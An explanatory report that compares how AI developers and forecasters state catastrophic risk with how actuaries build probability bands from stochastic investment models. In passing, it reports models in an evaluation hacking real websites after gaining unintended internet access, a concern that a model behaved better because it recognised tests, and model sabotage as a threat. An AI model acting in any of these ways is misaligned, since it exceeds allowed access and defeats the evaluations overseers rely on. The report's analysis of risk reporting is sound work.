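# Ranges instead of single numbers for AI catastrophe risk: what actuarial investment models offer

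## How AI developers and forecasters state catastrophic risk today

Actuaries judge whether a pension fund or an insurer will be able to pay what it has promised. To forecast the return on a fund's investments, they simulate thousands of possible futures and report the range within which the return should fall with a stated probability, rather than a single number. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar forecasting problem. Their systems might contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with an engineered virus or the loss of human control over civilisation, and outsiders want to know how likely that is. At present the companies answer mostly in words such as "low". Individual researchers tend to give a single percentage, and their percentages differ widely.

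Developers and forecasters could report catastrophic risk as a range, the way actuaries report investment results. A range shows how much its author does not know. But actuaries can study a long record of good and bad years in the markets, and there is no record of an AI catastrophe. How much of the actuarial practice still applies to AI depends partly on what the numbers mean, so this report first defines some statistical terms.

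### Points, ranges and distributions

A point estimate is a single number, such as "5%", given without saying how far off it may be. A range, which statisticians usually call an interval, has a lower and an upper value and a stated chance of containing the quantity, so 90% ranges should contain the truth about nine times in ten. A range summarizes a distribution, which describes how probability is spread over the possible values. A percentile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so 95% of it lies below the 95th percentile. A 90% range usually runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The median is the 50th percentile, and the mean is the average of all the values, each weighted by its probability.

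The median and mean are equal in a symmetrical distribution but can differ greatly in a skewed one. Suppose an insurer's storm losses next year have a median of $1 million and a 90% range from $100,000 to $10 million, and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The mean is about $2.7 million, because a few very bad years raise the average and losses can't fall below zero to offset them. If the insurer becomes less certain and the range widens to between $50,000 and $20 million, the mean roughly doubles to about $5.3 million, even though the median stays the same.

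Uncertainty also comes from two sources. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness that remains even for someone who understands the process. A player who knows that a die is fair still cannot predict the next throw. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the process itself, such as whether the die is loaded. A thousand throws would remove most of that ignorance but would not reduce the randomness. Actuaries have a somewhat similar record in the history of prices and dividends. No such record exists for AI catastrophe, so most of the doubt about its probability is epistemic.

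### Ratings in words

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports under its own rulebook, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In them it gives an overall judgement of each catastrophic threat it treats as a priority. Anthropic (2026) says on the policy's web page that these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but it states the results in words rather than numbers.

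The first of the series, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), covered four threats. One was sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated that risk "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating to the risk that individuals or small groups use AI to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Its rating was "very low" for automated research and development (R&D), where AI speeds up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power or escapes control, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons, which better-resourced groups might build.

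Only the last of these ratings uses separate words for the level of risk and the uncertainty about it. None includes a number, so a reader cannot tell whether "very low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later report in the series, remarked that there seems to be no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", which leaves the conclusion "kind of vibey". Readers also attach quite different probabilities to such words.

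In its account of severity, Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that could cause a very large increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, such as a proportional increase of 50% or more. Readers can infer little about absolute risk from that figure without knowing the starting probability. A 50% increase would add 0.05 percentage points to a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, but 10 points to a 20% chance.

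The sabotage rating is one of several assessments Anthropic has made of roughly the same threat. The first was a trial run by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. After the February report, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and then its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which calls the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings". A model is misaligned, roughly, when it acts on aims that its makers would reject.

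| Date | Models | Rating of the misalignment risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" | Bowman and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | "low" | Anthropic |

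In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had gone up but still called it "very low". In August it changed that designation, mostly because of greater uncertainty rather than higher risk, by its own account. In the system card released with two later models, Anthropic cited "our increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The August text also said that the company's arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

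When a developer describes risk with a single word, such as "low", that word has to convey both the level of risk and the uncertainty about it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "very low" meant a 90% range from 0.01% to 0.1%. A developer that became less sure might widen this to a range from 0.01% to 1%. A developer that found its models to be more dangerous might raise both ends, to 0.1% and 1%. Both could reasonably call the result "low", and a reader who saw only that word could not tell whether the developer had become less sure or had found its models to be more dangerous.

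Anthropic may still have been right to move the rating. Several of the claims in the August report concern expected harm, which is a mean, and as with the insurer's storms, a wider spread alone can raise a mean. If "low" describes the mean, greater uncertainty is a good reason to abandon "very low". If it describes the most likely level, the change looks more like a safety margin. Uncertainty and bad news are also hard to separate here. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic had acted on uncertainty and not on new evidence, but the incidents were evidence about whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz pointed to an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old runs after similar trouble at OpenAI. Much of the case for a low rating rests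 on the argument that Anthropic would notice such behaviour, and the delay weakens that argument.

Mowshowitz also objected that the total misalignment risk could never have been "very low". In the August report, Anthropic rates one part of that risk, misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose, as "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. The objection works if the overall rating includes deliberate engineering, though Anthropic used the "low" rating to justify confining its main analysis to misalignment that emerges by itself. Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium" for the whole. Anthropic had a Claude model review the draft with access to internal documents. The published review, which The Next Web quoted, describes the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, but the published rating does not show how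 far apart they were.

In August Anthropic also corrected its February rating of weapons risk from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters that should stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with the models and grade their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The February assessment had not treated the platforms as a source of risk. A search of the traffic found 1,197 high-risk transcripts, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the other 62 and 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

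This episode complicates the case for replacing the words with ranges. The February rating failed because it rested on an incomplete picture of the safeguards, not because a number in a sound calculation was slightly wrong. Statisticians would call this model uncertainty (doubt about whether the form of the model is right), as opposed to parameter uncertainty (doubt about the numbers that go into it). A 90% range calculated from the February picture would have had the same flaw, unless someone had deliberately widened it to allow for things they had not thought of. Anthropic drew a similar lesson and wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

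### What outside reviewers made of the ratings

METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, has reviewed several of these judgements. One review covered Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 document that is separate from the general risk report but gives the same rating for sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it found several supporting claims weak without further analysis, and worried that the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them as tests. METR's confidence was based partly on evidence from outside the report, since the public had by then used the model for weeks without a major incident.

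METR was more critical of the February report on automated R&D, concluding that it did not adequately support its rating of "very low". Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse, and its framing unlikely to produce well-calibrated answers. In one place Anthropic had counted a missing reply as a "no". It also overlooked the possibility that AI speeds up AI research substantially before it can automate the work completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone, but it accepted "very low" because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field.

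Both ratings began with "very low", and METR accepted both, but it thought one had much weaker support in the published argument. A range could have shown some of that difference, since an author with a small survey should publish a wider range than one with months of experience. The review would still have been necessary, because an overconfident author can publish a narrow range whatever the evidence.

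By August, Anthropic had also grown more doubtful about automated R&D. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), quoted the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. METR, which had extensive access to private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automation.

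### Thresholds in place of ratings

OpenAI and Google DeepMind organise their published safety policies around capability thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities and defines two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the "Critical" level could open new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. Reaching a level triggers stronger safeguards.

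These categories describe what a model can do, and a company can test for them, which is a real advantage over a probability that no experiment can check. They don't measure how likely a catastrophe is once the safeguards are in place. There is also uncertainty when a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. "Cannot rule out" describes the upper end of a range. OpenAI thought the probability that Astra was beyond the threshold was high enough to justify a delay, but the phrase doesn't specify whether that probability was 2% or 40%.

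### Numbers from individuals

People who work on AI are often more willing than their employers to give a figure. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), reported an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, after one of Hubinger's colleagues had resigned over similar concerns. The Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter described the estimate as covering a decade and added that Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk.

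Hubinger had also been one of the two internal reviewers of the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues, which described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". The two assessments need not contradict each other, because the pilot report concerned one company's models in the summer of 2025, while the personal estimate concerns extinction from any AI system over ten years, including systems not yet built. Spread evenly over the decade, a 10% chance comes to about 1% a year, but someone who thinks today's models are fairly safe would put most of the risk in the later years. A risk figure is almost meaningless without the event and time span it refers to, and headlines tend to omit at least one of them.

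In a 2023 interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at between 10% and 25%. At an Axios event in September 2025, he spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Neither statement gave a date, and both cover more than extinction. The earlier one looks like a range, but Amodei did not say how likely the true value was to lie within it, so it is hard to say what would count as falling outside. It is also unclear whether he had grown more worried by 2025 or had just stopped mentioning the lower end. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asked for a careful discussion of AI risks and warned against treating them in a quasi-religious way. Stating estimates with a defined event, a date and an honest range would be one way to meet that standard.

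Hubinger's "more than 10%" is half a range, with a floor and no ceiling. It is compatible with 11% and with 90%.

### Surveys and panels

The largest survey of AI researchers on catastrophic risk is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. They received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, though each question went to only some of them. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

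The median of 5% and the mean of 14% both accurately summarize the survey responses. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean. Journalists can therefore cite the same data to report that researchers see either a 5% or a 14% chance.

The same survey suggests that individual answers are imprecise. Some randomly selected respondents saw a version of the question with no time limit, and their median answer was again 5%. Others saw a version, also with no time limit, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, even though this event cannot be more probable, since it excludes every other way AI could lead to the same outcome. If a change of wording can double the typical answer in the wrong direction, a respondent's "5%" should probably have a wide range around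 it, but the survey did not ask for one.

A newer panel shows how much estimates depend on which event experts are asked about. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025 over three rounds of the Delphi method, in which panel members see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. According to the project's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current trends continue.

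That sounds far more alarming than 5% in a century, but both results can be right because "catastrophic outcomes" need not mean extinction. The 18 probabilities are also hard to combine. The chance that at least one of the risks leads to catastrophe would be 85% or more if they were independent, but could be as low as 10% if they all tended to occur in the same bad future. Calculating the total requires knowing how the risks are correlated, a familiar problem to anyone who models a portfolio of shares and bonds.

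*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results of a 2022 tournament on humanity's largest risks, run by the Forecasting Research Institute with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The gap persisted even though participants had months to debate and could win money for persuasive reasoning. It is unknown whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to questions about 2100, so the superforecasters' record doesn't settle which group to believe.

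The spread of such answers, for example from 0.38% to 3%, measures disagreement between people, while the range that actuaries would want measures one person's uncertainty. If every member of a panel answers 5%, each might still admit, if pressed, that anything from 0.1% to 30% is possible. On another panel, half of the members might answer 0.1% and half 25%, all without any doubts. A survey that collects one number from each person would show no spread on the first panel and a wide spread on the second, even though only the first panel's members are unsure.

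In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. The two groups then spent weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for the questions on which they really differed. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, so the difference had narrowed from 250-fold to a little over 160-fold. A simple average of the two starting medians is about 12.6%, which does not represent the typical view of either group.

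The researchers also asked about a wider class of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate was about 30% and the concerned group's was about 40%. So much of the 250-fold gap seems to come from disagreement about how soon things could go wrong and which outcomes count, more than about whether AI is dangerous.

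## How an actuarial investment model produces a probability band

A probability band is a series of ranges, one for each future date, that form a strip on a chart. Actuaries can compute one with a stochastic investment model, a set of equations with random terms that simulates possible futures for inflation, dividends, share prices and interest rates. British actuaries turned to these models around 1980, after many insurers had given away guarantees they expected to cost nothing and found them expensive.

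### Why a single rate of return stopped working

For a long time British life insurers held mainly fixed-interest loans and bonds, and long-term inflation was close to zero. An actuary could reasonably assume a single interest rate for everything. After the mid-twentieth century, insurers and pension funds bought far more shares, retail prices kept rising, and interest rates rose with them.

The problem became acute with unit-linked policies, in which the insurer invests the customer's premiums in a fund, often of shares, and the payout follows the fund's value. Many insurers also promised that the payout would not fall below a fixed sum, such as the total of the premiums. *Reserving, Pricing and Hedging for Policies with Guaranteed Annuity Options* (Wilkie, Waters and Yang, 2003) reports that shares performed so well in the 1960s and early 1970s that these guarantees seemed very unlikely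 to matter, so insurers neither charged for them nor set money aside. Share prices then fell sharply in the mid-1970s.

A point estimate doesn't help an actuary price a guarantee like this. If the actuary assumes that shares will return 7% a year, the fund ends well above the guaranteed sum and the guarantee costs the insurer nothing. The guarantee costs money only if returns are much worse than the estimate, so the insurer needs to know how likely such returns are and how bad they could get.

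The actuary Sidney Benjamin used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the uncertain inputs at random many times and collecting the results into a distribution. He drew from actual past yearly returns. David Wilkie, then at the Edinburgh insurer Standard Life, disliked this because no simulated year could be worse than the worst year on record, as he recalled in Expanding Horizons' *An Interview With David Wilkie* (2019). Wilkie fitted a normal distribution (the bell curve) to the same returns, which allowed for worse years, but he had to assume the shape of the curve in a region where he had no data.

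Both men joined the group of actuaries who produced the *Report of the Maturity Guarantees Working Party* (1980). Its method was to simulate many futures and hold enough money to cover the guarantees in, say, 99% of them. The working party's model covered only shares. When the Faculty of Actuaries in Edinburgh discussed the report, one member suggested that inflation probably influenced dividends, and Wilkie set out to build a larger model that included inflation and long-term interest rates.

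Wilkie (1984) argued in *A Stochastic Investment Model for Actuarial Use* that actuaries should look at the range of possible returns as well as the average. Otherwise, an actuary cannot know whether "any single figure he chooses is sufficiently much 'on the safe side'". Wilkie submitted the paper in November 1984, and it appeared in print in 1986.

### Four series in a cascade

Wilkie used four series of yearly figures from 1919 to 1982: retail prices, dividends on British shares, the dividend yield (dividends divided by share price), and the yield on Consols. Consols are government bonds with no fixed repayment date, and their yield stood in for long-term interest rates in general. He did not need a separate series for share prices, because dividing dividends by the dividend yield gives the price. He left out property because there was no long enough record.

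Influence in the model runs in one direction, a structure Wilkie called a cascade. Each simulated year begins with inflation, which depends only on its own past and a random draw. The dividend yield comes next, rising when inflation is high and otherwise drifting back towards a long-run level of around 4%. A 1% rise in retail prices eventually raises dividends by 1%. The Consols yield is the sum of a real interest rate, which averages 3.5%, and a slow-moving average of past inflation that represents the inflation investors expect. The dividend yield, dividends and the Consols yield each have their own random draw.

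Simulating the four series together captures links that separate forecasts would miss. A burst of inflation raises the dividend yield at first, which lowers share prices, but over the following years it also raises dividends, and prices recover. In Wilkie's results, the correlation between inflation and the money return on shares was −0.26 over one year and +0.78 over a hundred years. An insurer that estimated ranges for inflation and share returns separately would get the combined risk wrong.

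Speakers in the Faculty's debate, which was printed with the paper, were friendly about the method but much more critical of the details. C. W. McLean, who opened the debate, cited economic research in which interest rates also affect inflation. Wilkie replied that this effect had proved statistically weak and made little difference to long-term results. McLean also questioned how the model handles outside events. Wilkie had written that nobody can forecast wars, famines and natural disasters far ahead, and that the random draws cover their effects. McLean thought events such as the end of the gold standard could change the parameters themselves. A bad draw in Wilkie's model disturbs inflation for a few years before it moves back toward its old average, but inflation in a real economy might settle at a new average.

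### The inflation equation and its band

Inflation drives everything else in the model, and its equation is short enough to give in full. Let I(t) be inflation in year t, measured as the change in the natural logarithm of the price index, so that 0.05 means prices rise by about 5.1%. Then:

I(t) = 0.05 + 0.6 × [I(t − 1) − 0.05] + 0.05 × Z(t)

The first 0.05 is the long-run mean. The 0.6 is the carry-over, the share of last year's departure from the mean that persists into this year. Z(t) is a random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the 0.05 in front of it sets the size of a typical shock.

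Suppose inflation starts at its mean and the first three draws are 1.2, −0.4 and 0.5. In the first year, inflation is 0.05 + 0 + 0.06, or 0.11. In the second, 0.6 of the 0.06 excess over the mean carries over, so inflation is 0.05 + 0.036 − 0.02, or 0.066. In the third, it is 0.0846. Adding the three figures and undoing the logarithm puts prices at about 1.30 times their starting level in this simulated future. A computer generates 10,000 such futures, sorts the price levels at each date, and discards the lowest 500 and the highest 500. The remaining price levels give the 90% range for that date.

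For prices alone the same band follows from exact arithmetic, because a sum of bell-curve draws is itself a bell curve. Starting from average inflation, with today's price level as 1, it looks like this:

| Years ahead | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | 90% range for average yearly inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.14 | −3.2% to 14.1% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1.28 | 1.81 | −1.9% to 12.6% |
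| 10 | 0.94 | 1.65 | 2.90 | −0.7% to 11.2% |
| 20 | 1.15 | 2.72 | 6.43 | 0.7% to 9.8% |

After one year prices should be between 0.97 and 1.14 times today's, and after ten years between 0.94 and 2.90 times. Actuaries call this widening range a funnel of doubt. Much of the width comes from the carry-over of inflation from one year to the next. A shock adds its full size to the price level in the first year, 0.6 of that in the second, 0.36 in the third, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times its original size. If each year's inflation were independent of the last, the ten-year range would run only from 1.27 to 2.14.

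The last column narrows while the price range widens. Years of high and low inflation partly cancel, so average inflation over twenty years is easier to predict than inflation next year. Wilkie concluded that inflation is relatively more certain in the long run than in the short run. McLean called this result specious, because it follows from the assumption that inflation always returns to a fixed mean. I. C. Lumsden, who closed the debate, thought it conflicted with the common-sense view that the distant future is less certain than the near future.

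Wilkie's own tests support the critics. When he set the carry-over to 1, so that inflation never returned to a mean, the standard deviation of average inflation over a hundred years rose from 1.3 to 32 percentage points. The simulated futures then included both runaway inflation and runaway deflation, and he found the deflations economically unrealistic. He had good statistical grounds for preferring 0.6, because the estimate was much the same whichever period he fitted. But with that value the equation guarantees a narrow long-run range, so an actuary shouldn't be impressed by the narrowness.

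### Doubt about the mean

Wilkie was much less sure of the long-run mean. He wrote that anything from 0.04 to 0.10 might be justifiable, depending on the period considered. R. S. Clarkson, another speaker, cited figures from Wilkie's supporting notes showing that inflation averaged about 3.5% a year from 1919, when prices were near a peak, 6% from 1933, when they were near a trough, and 7% from 1946.

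This is parameter uncertainty, and it moves the whole band. If inflation starts at its mean and the mean is 0.04, the median price level after ten years is 1.49 and the 90% range runs from 0.85 to 2.63. With a mean of 0.10, the median is 2.72 and the range runs from 1.54 to 4.79. The standard band, which uses a mean of 0.05, has its 95th percentile at 2.90. A price level near the top of the standard band is therefore close to the median under another justifiable mean, and the standard band alone doesn't show this.

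A longer record would not necessarily have helped. McLean recalled an example from Wilkie's earlier work, in which an observer in 1914 looks back over more than 250 years of British prices and confidently concludes that mean inflation is zero. Another speaker, Jack Plymen, wanted to use only the last twenty years or so, arguing that the 1920s had little bearing on the 1980s. Wilkie asked whether Plymen thought the 1980s would have no bearing on the 2020s and, if so, how insurers and pension funds could do business that far ahead. That's a fair reply, but the need to make long-term promises doesn't make the past a good guide to them.

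A. P. Limb asked whether, if nobody knew the mean, the model did more than illustrate what would happen under whichever mean the user picked. Limb had earlier called it lazy to write down one optimistic and one pessimistic future, and now wondered whether the profession was back in the same position, with two random projections instead of two fixed ones.

Wilkie made the parameters random too. Before each simulated future, the computer draws a mean, a carry-over and a shock size from distributions that reflect how precisely the data determine them, and keeps them fixed for that future. The combined results then reflect uncertainty about the process as well as its randomness.

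Uncertainty about the mean matters more over longer periods, because random shocks partly cancel from year to year while an error in the mean affects inflation in the same direction every year. Suppose the mean is drawn from a distribution centred on 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.015, and inflation starts at the drawn mean. Uncertainty about the mean then accounts for about 16% of the variance of the (logarithmic) price level after ten years, and 43% after fifty. Someone must still choose the distribution for the mean, however, and the observer of 1914 would have centred it on zero and made it narrow.

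### Doubt about the form of the equation

Clarkson's main complaint was that the inflation series was "far too tame". Prices had doubled in the four years from 1914 and very nearly doubled again between 1973 and 1977. Wilkie's equation gives a four-year period that starts from average inflation about a 1 in 430 chance of a doubling. The two episodes suggest that the equation produces too few extremes, but they don't refute it, because seventy years contain many four-year periods and a doubling is more likely in one that begins with high inflation.

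The Institute of Actuaries later set up its own review, and the resulting *Report on the Wilkie Stochastic Investment Model* (Geoghegan, Clarkson and colleagues, 1992) raised the same concern. Several members thought that real inflation comes in bursts, with occasional large shocks that a bell curve does not reproduce. They also noted strong evidence that the model's errors did not follow a bell curve. But they found little to suggest that an equally simple model of the same kind would fit better, and they expected the alternatives to make little difference to long-term averages. The alternatives would matter more for extreme values, which actuaries need when setting money aside against disaster.

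More than a decade later, Wilkie and colleagues listed several rival investment models and wrote that none was authoritative. An actuary could run them all and take the most cautious answer, or pick a model at random for each simulated future. The second method needs a probability for each model, and they had "no solution" for choosing these probabilities. They could only suggest that actuaries use their subjective prejudices and explain what they have done.

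### From a band to a reserve

Pension funds and insurers care about how prices and shares will move because they have promised to make payments in the future. An asset-liability model simulates what a fund owns and what it owes in the same possible futures, to estimate how often its assets would fall short of its debts.

In a simple example, a fund promises to pay whatever goods worth £100,000 today will cost in ten years, and it keeps its money in a deposit that pays a fixed 6% a year. Under Wilkie's equation, a fund that starts with £100,000 falls short in about 40% of possible futures. Starting with £162,000 reduces this to 5%, and £223,000 reduces it to 0.5%. The fund chooses the failure rate it can accept, which determines the reserve it needs.

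Only the promise varies in this example, but in a real model the assets vary too, and the same simulated inflation affects both. That can make the results less sensitive to a wrong assumption about mean inflation. D. H. Loades, a pensions actuary in the 1984 debate, was not very worried about uncertainty in the mean, because inflation raises both a pension fund's liabilities and its investment returns. The fund with the fixed deposit doesn't have this protection. If the true mean is 0.07, its £223,000 falls short in 2.3% of futures instead of 0.5%. If the mean is 0.10, it falls short in 13%.

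Wilkie and colleagues applied the method to a guarantee that did great damage in Britain. Insurers had promised customers that at 65 they could turn each £1,000 of savings into a pension of £111 a year. The promise was harmless while interest rates were high but would become costly if rates fell or people lived longer. The three actuaries took a portfolio of policies with 10 to 40 years to run, simulated 10,000 futures from the market conditions at the end of 1984, and sorted the costs. The mean cost was £1.33 per £100 of premium. A reserve of £12.43, more than nine times the mean, would suffice in 99% of the simulated futures, and £20.95 would suffice in 99.9%.

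They repeated the exercise for later years and under different assumptions. The figures below, again per £100 of premium, are all for policies starting in 2002 and use a 1995 revision of Wilkie's model. For the last row, they let inflation become more erratic after unusual years.

| Assumptions | Mean cost | 99% reserve | 99.9% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rates projected from 1979–82 | £11.11 | £33.62 | £44.09 |
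| Death rates projected from 1991–94 | £21.96 | £53.15 | £67.39 |
| Death rates projected from 1991–94, erratic inflation | £26.44 | £77.15 | £107.80 |

Newer death rates raised the 99% reserve by 58%, and erratic inflation raised it by another 45%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% in the middle row adds only 27%. In this case, the assumptions behind the simulation mattered more than the percentile, which is probably what a board of directors would argue about. The death rates had no range because the researchers, like most actuaries of the time, entered them as a fixed forecast. They recommended making the death rates random as well.

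The percentile itself has to be chosen rather than calculated. Wilkie and colleagues called the choice a matter of judgement and complained that they had seen little discussion of the right level. They would be disturbed if 1% of insurers failed every year, but thought 1% failing at some point in the future might be "a rather good outcome". They came to prefer a different measure, the average cost across the worst 1% of futures. A percentile marks only where the worst cases start, so two portfolios with the same 99% reserve can have very different losses beyond it.

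Insurers can also use option pricing, trading assets so that their gains offset the cost of the guarantee. Boyle and Hardy, in *Reserving for maturity guarantees*, compared this approach with simulation and found that the two lead to very different ways of reserving. For the pension guarantees, Wilkie and colleagues concluded that trading could not solve the whole problem, because suitable assets were not for sale.

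Insurers hold such large reserves partly because investment losses do not average out across customers. If an insurer covers enough lives, the number of deaths will usually be close to what it expects. The Actuary (2014) calls the resulting band a "diminishing funnel of doubt", because the ratio of actual to expected deaths becomes steadier as deaths accumulate. But a market crash hits every policy that matures that year, so selling more policies increases the loss without making it more predictable.

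### The 1-in-200-year standard

The EU's Solvency II rules, which took effect in 2016, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive the next twelve months with a probability of 99.5%. People in the industry describe this as withstanding a 1-in-200-year event. An insurer can calculate the required capital with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, with its own simulation model.

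As with the AI forecasts, the time span matters. A 0.5% chance of failure each year adds up to about 14% over thirty years, while the working party's 99% standard allows a 1% chance of failure over the whole life of a policy. The two standards aren't directly comparable, because an insurer under Solvency II must meet the test again every year and raise more capital if it falls short.

The standard also requires insurers to estimate events so rare that their data may not include any. Wilkie had 64 years of figures. If the chance of a 1-in-200 year is the same every year, a 64-year record has a 73% chance of containing none, and it would take almost 600 years of data to be 95% sure of seeing at least one. Insurers can get more observations from monthly or daily prices, but then they have to assume something about how short-term movements combine to produce a terrible year. For storms and earthquakes,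 they also simulate the physical events.

The 99.5th percentile depends heavily on the shape the modeller gives the tail. It lies 2.6 standard deviations from the mean on a bell curve and 3.3 on one common fat-tailed curve (Student's t with four degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation). The choice of curve hardly matters at the 95th percentile, where the figures are 1.6 and 1.5, but it matters even more at the 99.9th, where they are 3.1 and 5.1. A few decades of yearly data are enough to check the 95th percentile fairly well, but they give very little evidence about which curve is right further out. Wilkie and colleagues found that monthly British share returns from 1950 to 2001 had much fatter tails than a bell curve. This is a reason to choose the more cautious shape, but it doesn't settle how cautious to be.

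### What the method needs

Actuaries can produce these bands because inflation and share returns come from a process that repeats. Each year adds one more figure, and 64 annual figures were enough to fit an equation, although its mean was uncertain and its tails were too thin. The price index can also be observed, so anyone who drew the ten-year band in 1984 could check in 1994 whether the index had landed inside it. Researchers have since checked how such ranges fared.

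The outcome can be looked up in an index, but Wilkie warned that a single observation cannot verify an expected value. A proper test would need a series of occasions with the same starting conditions, followed over periods that don't overlap. For that reason his paper avoided forecasts from any particular date. He did bring one to the meeting, based on the previous Friday's closing prices, and said he could safely publish it because there had not been enough experience to prove him wrong.

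Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe next year at between 0.1% and 1% has no index to check that range against afterwards. A year without a catastrophe is the expected outcome at either figure.

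## What a range around the probability of a single event means

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2040 at between 1% and 20%. By the end of 2040, everyone will know whether the catastrophe happened, but nobody will be able to look up whether its probability had been 1%, 8% or 20%, the way they could look up the value of a price index.

Actuaries use ranges for some quantities that nobody observes, such as the long-run mean of inflation in Wilkie's model. But that mean affects inflation every year, so each new year of data gives some information about it. A catastrophe that can happen only once produces no such series of data, and it isn't obvious what a range around its probability describes.

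### A distribution over a frequency

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem. The Reactor Safety Study, an official US report from 1975, estimated how often reactor accidents would kill a given number of people, and a review committee's main criticism concerned the uncertainty of those estimates. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) noted that whenever analysts present such results, someone asks how confident they are in them. They thought there was a valid point behind the question, though it seems confused because a probability already expresses confidence.

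Kaplan and Garrick first distinguished probability from frequency. A frequency is how often something happens in repeated trials, real or imagined. A probability, in their usage, is a degree of confidence. They illustrated this with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower. A person can be that confident that a one-off event will happen without any data on how often such events happen. To people who say they have too little data to use probability, Kaplan and Garrick replied that in such cases there is nothing else to use.

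A second-order distribution, which is a distribution over the value of a probability, combines the two ideas. If one reactor ran for millions of years, counting its accidents would give a frequency, say one accident in 20,000 years. Nobody has run this experiment, so the analyst is unsure of the frequency and describes that doubt with a distribution over its possible values. The analyst can then state definitely how confident they are in the estimate, for example 90% confident that the frequency is no higher than one accident in 5,000 years.

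Kaplan and Garrick also wanted analysts to add an "other" category, with its own distribution, for scenarios that nobody has thought of. The fact that no such scenario has happened yet is always available as evidence for this category. The contractors' unfiltered access that Anthropic overlooked in February 2026 would have belonged here. Analysts have to judge how much to allow for such oversights, and someone who is overconfident about the rest of an analysis will probably be overconfident about this too.

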